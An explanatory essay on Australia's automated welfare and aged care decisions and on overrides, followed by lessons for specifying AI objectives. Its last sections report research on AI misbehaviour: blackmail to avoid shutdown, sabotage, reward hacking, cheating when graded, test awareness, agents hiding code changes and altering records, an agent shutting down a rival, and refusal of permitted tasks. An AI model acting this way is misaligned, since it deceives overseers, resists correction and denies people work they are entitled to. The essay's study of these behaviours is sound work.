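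The Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". According to a summary released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, the Commissioner observed that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and that some had colluded to hide that it wasn't. The Commissioner also observed that the institutions that should have stopped it had been ineffective, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about federal departments.

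### Why better data would not have been enough

The false inference about income was a measurement error that payslips for each fortnight would have corrected. But Robodebt also lacked a legal basis. The law tied benefits to what people earned in each fortnight, so an average alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded this in court in November 2019, in a case about a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato.

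The scheme also moved the burden of proof to the recipient. Previously, officials who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, sometimes years later, and used the average if the recipient could not. People who had thrown away their payslips could therefore end up with a debt.

Fixing one of these faults would not have fixed the others. If Parliament had made averaging legal, the woman in the example would still have received a false bill for A$5,850. But if officials had first asked her employer for the dates of her wages, the average would have done her little harm. A mismatch between someone's annual and reported income is a sensible reason to investigate, but the government used it to decide who owed money.

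### Eight levels of home care

Support at Home is the national programme that pays for older people's care in their own homes. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Moving up or down one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000.

An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a long digital questionnaire about physical, mental and social needs. It includes 11 clinically validated tests, such as mobility and memory tests, which the assessor uses as needed. An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

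Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe three layers in the funding algorithm:

- what the person can and cannot do
- how well the person's current help meets those needs
- "compounding factors" that make the person's case more complex than others with similar abilities and help

The tool therefore has the form of an ordinary decision rule. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists the tool is not artificial intelligence. The article also points out that Robodebt's officials sent debt notices without speaking to anyone, whereas an assessor still interviews each older person.

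However, the assessor influences the result only through the answers. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a Senate hearing in April 2026 where officials explained that an assessment can take up to three hours, and that the algorithm does not use anything the assessor writes in the free-text boxes. Those notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. An assessor who sees something important that no question covers would naturally record it in those boxes, so the algorithm ignores the kind of information in Meehl's broken-leg example.

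An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision, but must also accept the algorithm's level. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, answered that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. On this account, the delegate decides whether the answers describe the person accurately, and the law determines the outcome based on those answers.

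The software still has an override button. Assessors may use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. According to the department's papers, anyone who uses the button must give a reason, and the department would monitor its use and follow up with organisations whose staff used it for other purposes. The ban has no exception for Indigenous Australians, although the tool includes a memory test designed for them.

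### The argument for removing the override

The department wants people with similar needs to receive similar funding. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the Senate that the old system's "high degree of discretion" had produced very different results depending on where people lived and who assessed them. Level four, then the highest level, made up 20 to 25% of home care package approvals nationally, but as much as 60% in some jurisdictions.

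Regions differ in age and health, which could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The figure is a good reason to distrust unrestricted judgment, and it fits the research on experts and formulas. Pugh's other evidence is weaker. He took A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that assessors had given some people more than they needed, but people can also leave money unspent because they can't find a carer. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, blamed a more recent A$1.4 billion underspend mainly on providers' limited capacity.

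Rae also defends the tool as faster. In The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), he puts the median wait for an assessment at under a month, down from as long as ten months under the old system. This compares a typical wait now with some of the worst waits before. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* gives a fairer starting point, an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025. A drop from there to under a month would still be an improvement, but it is little reason to rule out overrides. The interview takes most of the time, so letting assessors change the level in a few cases would not add many hours.

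The algorithm always gives two people with identical answers the same level. But two assessors may record different answers for the same person, and people with the same answers may have different needs. About 24% of assessments took place over the phone, where it is harder to notice that someone can't get out of a chair.

### How the department built the tool

A tool that sets funding levels should predict how much care a person needs to live well at home. According to the article in Hindustan Times, the best way to develop one is to assess many people, record the care they receive and check which amounts lead to good results. The article found no public evidence that the department had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support people who gave different answers would need.

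That method is defensible because a formula based on many experts' estimates can be steadier than any one expert, as individual whims tend to cancel out. But it will repeat any mistake that most of the experts share. The article adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound. That may be too pessimistic, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Only a comparison with real results would show which happens more.

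The department often cites a 2023 trial that collected 22,002 assessments. The consultants it hired to review the data, Taylor Fry, mainly considered whether the data could support a classification used alongside human funding decisions. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding, and said it was outside their task to judge whether it was good enough to replace the human decision-maker. They also found that the depression test and the two incontinence tests were each completed by fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for taking them.

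The department later collected more evidence, including over 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to revise the algorithm. But even that many assessments can't show that the funding levels are right if nobody recorded what care people turned out to need. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials also admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final version.

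### The Ombudsman's findings

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and review. Anderson published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and said there were serious questions about the algorithm's results.

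EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that Anderson confirmed assessors have no legal power to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate. He also found that the public could not learn how answers led to results, and that the trials the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This lapse is serious because the system relies on the assessors' answers.

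Orange City Life, a local news outlet, quotes Anderson's conclusion that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also thought the department had not understood, and might still not understand, key parts of the legal framework it had created.

Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are partly right. The algorithm is simple enough for experts to check, but the published legal rules contained only its first two layers and left out the equations for the compounding factors. The department released more information on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the new information to reproduce a person's result.

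The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or measure how often they were wrong. Individual complaints can't settle either question. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint from his report, about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months, and rightly treats it as an illustration rather than a statistic. The tool might still be more accurate on average than the assessors it overruled. But the Ombudsman showed that the department had not given the public good grounds to believe this, and that people had no adequate remedy if the tool was wrong in their case.

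### What the review figures show

Older people can ask the department to reconsider a decision within 28 days. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about ten times as many requests a month. The department had finished with 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
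| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not specified | 65 |

The department either changed or upheld the decision in 224 requests, and changed it in 59% of them. This high rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Aged Care Insite reports that assessors completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, so fewer than one in 200 led to a request. Many people who received too little may not have known that they could ask, or may have been too ill to try. Some of the changed decisions may also have resulted from an assessor's wrong answer rather than a fault in the algorithm.

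Complaints about how the tool assessed people with motor neurone disease did expose a fault in the rules. The disease can disable someone within months, but the tool's results had repeatedly failed to reflect that urgency. On 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for these patients. The rules now cover that exception, but assessors who interviewed the patients could probably have identified the problem sooner. If assessors had been able to change the results and record why, the department would have had a growing file of similar cases.

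The ban may also have hidden some human judgment without removing it. An assessor who thinks someone deserves level 5 can't choose level 5, but can record slightly worse answers and see whether the level changes. It isn't known how often this happens, and an auditor would find altered answers much harder to detect than an open override with a written reason.

### What a correction needs

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) shows how easily an error can go uncorrected by the people who are supposed to correct it. A man the Ombudsman calls Mr D applied for protection in Australia with his family. The Department of Home Affairs refused, and he appealed to a tribunal. One division of the tribunal set the refusal aside and told the department to consider him again. Three months later another division, which was handling his family's case, said it had no power to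 consider his application because the first division had already dealt with it.

The department recorded that the second division lacked jurisdiction, but not why. Its software then treated Mr D as if he had made an invalid appeal and automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay and work while he waited. The cancellation, in October 2023, was unlawful because he had made a valid appeal and won it.

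His lawyer sent the tribunal's decision to the department, which told Mr D to apply for a new visa. The department wrongly rejected his first application as invalid. It rejected his second because the cancellation still stood, although its files showed that the cancellation was unlawful. Meanwhile, his employer suspended him and the family had no income. When he complained, the department told him that it could not review a decision once made and that he should stop making new complaints about the matter. It granted his third application more than two months after the cancellation.

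Several people handled this case, so human involvement alone was not enough. Someone needed the authority to revoke the cancellation and the willingness to consider that the computer might be wrong. The record had to include the reason for the tribunal's decision, because the result alone was misleading. Mr D needed an explanation he could challenge and an answer before his family ran out of money. The department later agreed to apologise, tell him how to claim compensation, and examine why the correction had taken so long.

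Another of the Ombudsman's 2025 investigations concerned people who lost unemployment benefits for failing to meet the conditions of payment. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider whether cancelling a payment was appropriate, but the automated system kept cancelling payments without that step. It unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

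Parliament had foreseen some of the danger and required the employment department to set up protections for people dealing with its digital systems. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department paused this work in 2023 to wait for wider government reforms. The Ombudsman did not accept that a delay of more than three years was reasonable. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* reports that he called on all agencies to keep testing whether their automated decisions follow the law.

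In both the benefits case and the aged care case, someone who lost a payment or received too little care faced a decision that no official had been free to make differently, but for almost opposite reasons. Officials had legal discretion over benefits, but the software prevented them from using it. Aged care assessors have an override button, which the law forbids them to use to correct a funding level.

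### Would overrides bring back inconsistency?

Letting assessors change results would bring back some inconsistency. If one organisation's assessors changed 2% of results and another's changed 30%, funding would again depend on where people lived. Assessors also deal directly with families, who will nearly always ask for more funding.

The extra money matters because the programme already had more than 106,000 people waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. If assessors raised 25,000 people by one level each year, at A$5,300 to A$20,000 per person, it would cost between A$130 million and A$500 million a year. That is about 1% or less of the aged care budget, which Rae puts at A$44 billion. But unless the government added the money, other people would wait longer or receive less.

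These risks depend heavily on how the override is designed. Judgment affected every case under the old system, but an assessor with an override would start from the algorithm's result and have to justify any change, so most results would probably stand. The department could publish each organisation's override rate and have another clinician examine a sample of the changes. If one region's rate was far above the others, the department could find out whether its assessors were too generous or the algorithm failed to account for something there.

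The Ombudsman recommended that delegates be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The clinical test is fairly narrow, since a delegate would have to explain which need the algorithm had missed. The best-interests test seems too broad for a programme with limited money, because almost anyone would be better off with more help. An override limited to clinical reasons would keep more of the consistency that the department values.

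### The government's route and the Senate's

The government has chosen an escalation route that is narrower than a general override. From 11 January 2027, an assessor who believes that the tool can't properly assess someone's complex condition will be able to refer the case to a delegate in the department. If the delegate agrees, the department will use what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach". Rae describes escalation and override as "importantly different", though he argues that the government's approach is consistent with the Ombudsman's.

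This route lets a small group of delegates see difficult cases from across the country and treat them more consistently than thousands of assessors can. It also gives someone the authority to depart from the algorithm, which nobody had before. But a person with an ordinary condition and a plainly wrong result may not qualify. The delegates will also need to work quickly. Rae expects about half a million assessments this year, so if assessors referred just 2% of them, the delegates would have 10,000 cases to decide. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the plan sensible but said the ways to appeal still needed clarification.

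The Weekly Times reports that the government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations and that Rae said the department accepted the others at least in principle. But the department only "noted" the recommendation on the general override. The government has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, and the review should be public in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the algorithms' results with clinicians' assessments and with what happens to people afterwards, they could provide the evidence that the Ombudsman's inquiry did not.

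The Senate referred Support at Home to a committee on 4 November 2025, three days after the programme began (Senate Community Affairs References Committee, *Support at Home Program*). In the *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care lists flaws in the assessment tool, long waits and higher prices among the problems that too often speed up older people's decline.

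The committee's interim report in late November 2026 made 19 recommendations. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) highlights the recommendations that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their services. HeadTopics reports that the committee wants the law changed immediately so that clinicians can override the algorithms during an assessment, rather than after a referral to the department. The Greens senator who chairs the inquiry and the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, both criticised the present system.

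Senators argue that the algorithms often underestimate people's needs. They may be right, but the queue for Support at Home funding is poor evidence of this. More than 6,400 people died while waiting for that funding. An override could have moved some of them up the queue, but it would not have created more places. The committee's argument is stronger for people who were given the wrong level or priority and had no quick way to correct it.

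Ruston has also introduced a bill to restore the override. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm was wrong. Liao writes that the bill is before the Senate. An online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate has since passed such a bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, but a campaigner's petition is weak evidence of what Parliament has done.

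### A general law on automated decisions

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions across government and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations but has not carried them out. Kate Chaney MP's page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the independent member's attempt to do so through legislation. The bill, which she introduced on 7 September 2026, would require the government to disclose where it uses automated decisions, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk ones, and give people a right to fast review.

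In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people, leaving staff more time for complex cases. But she objects to fixing systems one at a time after people have complained. Disability groups have the same worry about new automated assessments in the national disability insurance scheme. In Chaney's survey of her own electorate, more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, though the figure may not hold for the whole country.

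An override would probably have helped some of the older people whose assessors disagreed with the algorithm. It would have done less against Robodebt, because some officials were hiding the scheme's legal problem, and staff who trusted their department would have had no reason to override a debt notice. The monitoring body matters more in such a case, if it can demand the legal advice and test the calculations itself. Chaney's bill is before the House of Representatives, where private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support.

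## What this implies for specifying the goals of AI systems

The Australian algorithms applied formulas that officials had chosen, whereas an AI system that manages money or writes software works out for itself how to meet the objective it is given. A gap in the objective can therefore lead to actions that nobody considered.

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) illustrates this with an invented AI financial adviser. A client who wants a comfortable retirement tells it to maximise her expected wealth when she retires. It chooses extremely risky investments, because a small chance of an enormous fortune raises the average. The designers then change the objective to maximising the probability that she has at least a minimum comfortable sum. The new objective contains a goal condition, since every outcome either reaches that sum or falls short.

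### A retirement threshold

Suppose the client needs £500,000 and the adviser can choose between three plans.

| Plan | Possible results | Average | Chance of at least £500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10%: £10 million; 90%: nothing | £1,000,000 | 10% |
| Just enough | 96%: £500,000; 4%: nothing | £480,000 | 96% |
| Steady | 95%: £800,000; 5%: £450,000 | £782,500 | 95% |

With the first objective, the adviser picks the long shot, and nine in ten clients retire with nothing. With the second, it picks "just enough", which beats "steady" by one percentage point. Almost any client would prefer "steady", which leaves her £300,000 richer if things go well and only £50,000 short if they go badly. The threshold goal doesn't capture either advantage, because it counts £500,000 and £800,000 as the same success, and £450,000 and nothing as the same failure.

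The threshold also rewards desperate bets. If the client has £400,000 one year before retirement, a safe account has no chance of getting her to £500,000. So the adviser takes a bet that is equally likely to leave her with £500,000 or £100,000, although it loses her £100,000 on average.

A better formula would fix all this. If the adviser minimises the average shortfall below £500,000, it chooses "steady", which has an average shortfall of £2,500, compared with £20,000 for "just enough" and £450,000 for the long shot. That formula still doesn't count gains above £500,000, but the designers could instead score each result by the square root of her wealth, so that each extra pound adds less to the score but always adds something. "Steady" also wins under this formula. The limits of Markovian rewards don't matter here, because the whole reward can depend on her wealth on the last day.

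In Nay's story, the second version of the adviser fails for another reason. The client has plenty of money on paper, but the price of her investments would collapse if she tried to sell them. Counting only the cash she could raise would correct that. Nay also imagines an adviser that bets against certain companies and then causes a plane crash that hurts them. The client gets real cash, so a better measure of her wealth would not reveal the problem, which is that her instruction did not account for anyone else.

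### The cost of leaving something out

Two theoretical papers that predate current language models explain why such omissions matter and why they are hard to avoid. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Its example is a website that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The last two are harder to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only the first two.

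The four features compete for users' limited attention. In the example, the squares of their values can add up to at most 100, and the total value is the sum of the values themselves. Suppose none can fall below zero, and the site starts with high diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Stated objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
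| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the objective works well. Because revenue is low, gaining a point of it takes up less attention than the site frees by giving up a point of diversity. Past the halfway point, gaining a point of revenue takes up more attention than this trade frees, but the system continues because its score is still rising. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was good.

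The loss is limited in this version because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total can eventually fall below any level, however low, if:

- people value every feature and always prefer more of each
- the features compete, so raising one forever means lowering another forever
- any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad overall, usually because more of a feature becomes less valuable or more costly
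- at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do that much damage
- the objective never changes, always rewards more of the features it includes, and the system pursues it to the limit

A single omission is enough, and a different algorithm would not help.

The final assumption matters for goal conditions because once a condition is met, going further earns no reward. If the client had asked for a plan with at least a 95% chance of £500,000, the theorem would not apply. The adviser might still choose "just enough" over "steady", since both pass, but it would have no reason to sacrifice anything else to raise that chance to 96%. Nay's second objective looks like a threshold but has no such stopping point, because the adviser must maximise the *probability* of passing and can nearly always find some way to raise it from 99% to 99.9%.

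Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned feature exactly as it was, so that any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain. But the robot would need to know what those features are, and the designers left them out partly because they could not list them. The second is for people to revise the objective as they go. In the website example, they would reward revenue and quality until the midway stage and then stop or choose something else. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with their revisions. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe choice in the model is to switch the robot off at once.

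The robot in this model has no connection to human values except its stated objective. That was a natural assumption when most research concerned programs that learned by trial and error in games. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes how training on vast amounts of human writing has since given language models a good grasp of what people value. A modern language model asked to manage a website could explain why community well-being matters, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it would act on that explanation.

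### Objectives as contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, though it looks complete. Lawyers and economists have long accepted that nearly all contracts have such gaps. The people drafting them can't foresee everything, covering what they do foresee takes time, and some things can't be verified. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court decide once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each reason in AI design and conclude that a mistaken objective is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

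The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. It learns the job in an empty room, and then someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase. Law and custom add an unwritten term to the mover's contract, and a mover who ignores it may have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed.

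A designer could penalize a robot for breaking vases while it moves boxes, but the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical supplies for injured people, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing a community's values into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they don't recommend it. They conjecture that a robot will instead need to consult the norms around it, as a human mover does.

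When a job has several parts and only one is easy to measure, a strong reward for that part can make the whole job go worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of teachers, who may drill pupils for tests if their pay depends on test scores. A fixed salary could be better, even though the scores are accurate. A designer who can measure a self-driving car's speed but not its courtesy to other drivers may similarly need to weaken the reward for speed. An accurate, relevant goal condition can therefore do harm if the rest of the purpose isn't measured.

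The comparison with contracts is more persuasive about why gaps exist than about how to fill them. The human mover can lose reputation and income. A court can't fine the robot, so its designers have to supply equivalent consequences in training, which again requires them to write an objective.

### Adding more conditions

The most direct response to a gap is to write another condition. The client could limit the adviser to investments she can sell within a week, cap any one company at 5% of her savings, and forbid it to send money to third parties. Ordinary software outside the adviser can enforce limits like these, regardless of what the adviser understands. Few approaches work better for dangers that people can name in advance.

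Even simple conditions can be less exact than they look. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of speed limits. Their programs issued significantly different numbers of tickets for the same driving data. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result still applies if the designers miss one feature that can fall far enough, however many others they add.

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes what happens when organisations hand their written procedures to AI. A company's manual might tell staff to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. Experienced staff know that this annoys a customer who just wants the refund amount, but nobody wrote that down. After a bad call, the company adds a prohibition, and over the years these pile up.

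Li and Zhao suggest asking whether the existing variables can explain the failure. If the client retires on £500,000 and finds that she needs £550,000, the designers can move the threshold. If she has the money but can't sell her investments, they need a new variable, because no threshold on total wealth would fix the problem. Sometimes the system has the right variable but not its value. If it is programmed to consider the client's health but has no information about it, it should ask her. This approach is more useful than a general instruction to refer "complex cases" to a human. Li and Zhao offer the method for others to test, and it depends on staff being willing to report their failures. It also identifies new variables only after something has gone wrong, so it is poorly suited to preventing disasters such as plane crashes.

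### Learning the purpose from people

Designers can have a system infer its objective from what people do or approve, instead of writing the objective themselves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention methods that infer the reward that would explain people's behaviour, and others that predict a reward from people's feedback on a sample of actions. These methods can pick up preferences that people would struggle to put into words.

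But approval is also a proxy. Nay describes a robot hand that was trained to grasp a ball using feedback from people watching through a camera. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The evaluators knew what they wanted and still rewarded the wrong behavior. A client's approval of a financial adviser would be an even worse proxy, because she may not find out for twenty years whether the advice was good. A system that learns from people's past choices can also learn their prejudices, as Amsterdam feared when it trained its model on old investigations.

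Nay proposes drawing on judgments that society has already made. The third version of the adviser has the same threshold goal plus an instruction to act as the client's *fiduciary*, someone with a legal duty to put her interests first. Courts have applied that standard to thousands of disputes, so a model trained on their opinions has many examples of what it means. Kaplow found that standards usually take more effort to apply than rules. Nay argues that AI reverses this, because teaching a model a standard takes a lot of effort but applying it afterward takes little.

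Nay tested several of OpenAI's models on questions drawn from American court opinions about fiduciary duties. A model from 2020 got 27% right, worse than guessing, and the latest one at the time got 78%. Today's models are far more capable, so failing to understand the standard is probably no longer the main problem. But the test measured whether a model could recognise a breach of duty, not whether it would avoid one when managing money. A fiduciary duty to the client also doesn't protect the passengers on the plane, so the adviser would have to follow the other laws that do.

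### Training on principles and reasons

A third approach gives a model written principles and trains it to act on the reasons behind them. Claude's constitution, a document from Anthropic, describes how the company's Claude models should behave and why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of training on it in *Teaching Claude Why*.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different examples. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests.

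| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

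Training on thousands of examples of the right action had little effect until the examples also gave good reasons for it. Training on advice worked as well as training on the larger set of examples and used about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the advice was much less like the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

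The results also show how a goal condition can mislead. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like the tests, the models scored better on those tests but no better on separate audits of their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this direct training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer whose condition for release was "blackmail rate below 1%" would have approved the model and lost a useful warning sign of misbehaviour elsewhere.

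Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. They also warn that alignment produced by training directly on the tests "might not generalize well". Their experiments used older models and a limited set of tests. The results suggest that teaching reasons helps, but nobody should assume it has helped in untested situations.

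It is hard to predict how far a lesson from training will spread to other situations, whether the lesson is good or bad. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most badly designed graded tasks they could find. The model then cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that a grader would score its answer. By contrast, a model that other researchers had trained in 2025 to write insecure code began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

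Developers measure all this through proxies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In one study, models that often reasoned about how a test would judge them obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what most people would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were informative. A badly chosen measure can be worse than an imprecise one. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would score well on a test that counts refusals but would not help a person who needed it.

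### The discretion that principles leave

Written principles don't settle what to do when they conflict. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, Claude rewrote the training answers to fit the constitution, and leaving out that step raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on how Claude applied the principles to particular cases. With a different interpreter, the same document could have produced a model that behaved differently.

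In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten dilemmas to 1,649 Americans and 27 AI models from six companies. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. They presented each dilemma twice, with the options in a different order, and kept only consistent answers.

One dilemma closely resembles the Riverside bank's. A loan system accurately predicts who will default and rejects applicants from historically marginalised neighbourhoods three times as often as those from wealthy ones. The lender can keep its risk thresholds and refer those it rejects to financial counselling, which protects borrowers from debts they probably can't repay. Or it can adjust the thresholds to equalise approval rates and accept somewhat more defaults.

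Of the people who answered consistently, 57.5% kept the thresholds. Across the 23 models that answered reliably enough for the main comparison, 38.6% of consistent answers kept them, though the figure was 51.0% for the newest model from each company. Something in a model's training, rather than a document telling it to value both safety and equity, determines which option it favors. A lender who used one of these models for advice would not know which option that was.

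The comparison doesn't show which answer is right. A majority can be wrong, and the question presented the thresholds as a protection for borrowers, when they may mainly protect the lender. The question also offered counselling with only one of the options. Many people had no firm view, since about one in six changed their answer when asked again.

The models were much more uniform than the people. In another dilemma, a user with little money wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day at work. Among people, 64% thought the AI should first go through the practical consequences. The models gave that answer 98% of the time. A model used by millions would settle this question the same way nearly every time, although more than a third of the public disagrees. This would treat users consistently, but it would also turn a reasonable disagreement into a nearly fixed rule without a public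 vote.

Ranking the values wouldn't help much. Among the 504 people who answered all ten dilemmas consistently, only 23% made choices that fitted any fixed order of the five values. The rest might, for example, put safety above equity, equity above honesty and honesty above safety. The details of each dilemma gave them different reasons, so they weren't necessarily confused.

The trilemma in the title is that a company that can offer only a few models may be unable to serve each user as well as possible without serving some group much worse than the others. Mitic and colleagues calculated how far the best available model would fall short of each user's ideal. With three hypothetical models, one each for safety, honesty and autonomy, the average shortfall was 0.032, but it was 0.215 for people who cared most about equity. Replacing the safety model with an equity model raised the average to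 0.045 and cut the worst group's shortfall to 0.093. The college admissions committee faced the same kind of choice between two efficient rules. The shortfalls depend on how one measures a good match, and under another measure, balanced models did best. All the participants were Americans recruited online, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

### Where the comparison with public decisions breaks down

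Public officials exploit the wording of their targets too, as when the city's staff start with the homes just above the line. A lazy official usually does less than the rule intends. But an AI system can try far more options than a person, including some that no person would consider, so a capable one may do something entirely different from what the rule intends. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a program that OpenAI trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It scored highly by circling the same targets and never finishing the race.

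Letting an AI model make exceptions to its instructions also differs from letting a person override an algorithm. An override for Australia's aged care assessors would add a check by someone who has met the applicant and doesn't share the algorithm's faults. Allowing an AI model to depart from its instructions whenever it judges that their purpose requires it adds no such check, because the system whose judgment is in doubt decides when to use that judgment.

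Tests of AI agents give good reasons for doubt. In simulated workplaces, researchers at Anthropic have observed agents altering records, hiding a change to computer code and mislabelling a transcript. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」*, a Japanese news article from 2026, describes tests in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, shut down a rival agent. It also sometimes refused permitted tasks because it judged that they might lead to harm. Anthropic worries that such case-by-case judgment makes a model's behaviour harder to predict, even if it might look like the good sense Aristotle wanted from a judge.

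This strengthens the case for firm rules, by Schauer's reasoning. Outside limits and human approval make sense for actions that would be disastrous if the AI were wrong, even if they block some good decisions. The model's judgment may be fine for lower-stakes actions, such as writing an unusual letter to a customer.

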